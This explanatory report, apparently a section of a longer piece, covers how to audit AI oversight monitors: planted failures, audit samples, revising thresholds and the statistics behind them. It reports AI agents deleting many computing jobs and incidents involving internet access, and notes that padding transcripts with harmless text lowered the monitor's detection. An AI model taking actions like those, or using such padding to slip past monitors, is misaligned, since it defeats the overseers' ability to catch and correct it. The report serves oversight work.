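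People also dismiss correct alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use too long. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. Dismissed alarms should go into the audit pool along with the unflagged items, because both can contain failures that nobody has acted on.

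### What planted cases measure

One way to estimate h is to hide known failures among the items reviewers read and count how many they notice. Planted failures can also test the whole process from the first alarm to a human decision, which matters because a later step can discard a failure that an earlier step caught.

Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic from its own AI agents. A second filter, which removes 95% of the first monitor's alarms, passed four of the five on to researchers. With only five cases, the true pass rate could be as low as 34%. Two real incidents, in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, had also triggered the first monitor but never reached researchers. GovAI recommends that companies report what share of synthetic attacks reaches human reviewers, and what share of those the reviewers escalate.

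As with stand-ins, the result applies only to failures like the planted ones. Anthropic's first monitor flagged every transcript in one synthetic set that showed dangerous or scheming behaviour. It flagged 87% of a harder collection, but 63% when the researchers put 200,000 tokens (word pieces) of harmless text in front of those transcripts.

### Revising the threshold

When an audit finds a failure, the team can tell from its score whether lowering the threshold is practical. In the bell-curve example, catching a failure that scored 1.9 means lowering t from 2.33 to just below 1.9, which raises false alarms from 1% to 2.9%. Catching one that scored 0.2 would raise them to 42%. In that case the team needs a better scoring method or has to give the monitor more information, such as the function results behind a reply.

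Lowering the threshold on the same score doesn't invalidate the audit. Suppose the team finds two failures, scoring 1.9 and 1.6, after reviewing a sample of 3,000 unflagged items, and had agreed beforehand to lower t until it caught every failure in the sample. The false alarm rate rises to 5.5%, but the rule of three still gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the previously unflagged items are failures that still get through. This bound is wrong only if the sample contains none of the lowest-scoring failures that make up 0.1% of those items, which happens less than 5% of the time.

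A monitor retrained on the two failures, however, needs a new sample. It might learn to recognise only those two, and the old sample would then show no misses even though the miss rate had hardly changed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the developer to specify the filter, or a family of filters to choose from, before anyone looks at the audit labels. Different thresholds on one score can form such a family.

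The team should also search for similar failures, although it can't add any it finds to the random sample. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude's review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Even if those four were a random sample of such incidents, finding all of them is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. They also may not be representative, because they all came from tests built by the same outside partner. Reviewing a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over would provide separate evidence about what it missed.

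Audit results also go out of date. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged items a week for twelve weeks and find no failures, the average failure rate over that period is at most 0.025%. For a kind of failure that first appeared last week, only the last 1,000 reviews count, and the upper limit on its rate is 0.3%. As with estimates from unlabelled traffic, the count has to restart after a major update to the AI model.

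Changes to the monitor can take less work to check. Anthropic regularly updates its second filter without measuring how this affects detection. Only alarms that the old version would have passed on but the new one discards can become new misses, so reviewers could concentrate on those. The same applies when acceptable traffic changes and the operator raises t to bring false alarms back within their limit. Only items scoring between the old and new thresholds lose their alarm, so a sample of them shows how many more failures the higher threshold will let through.
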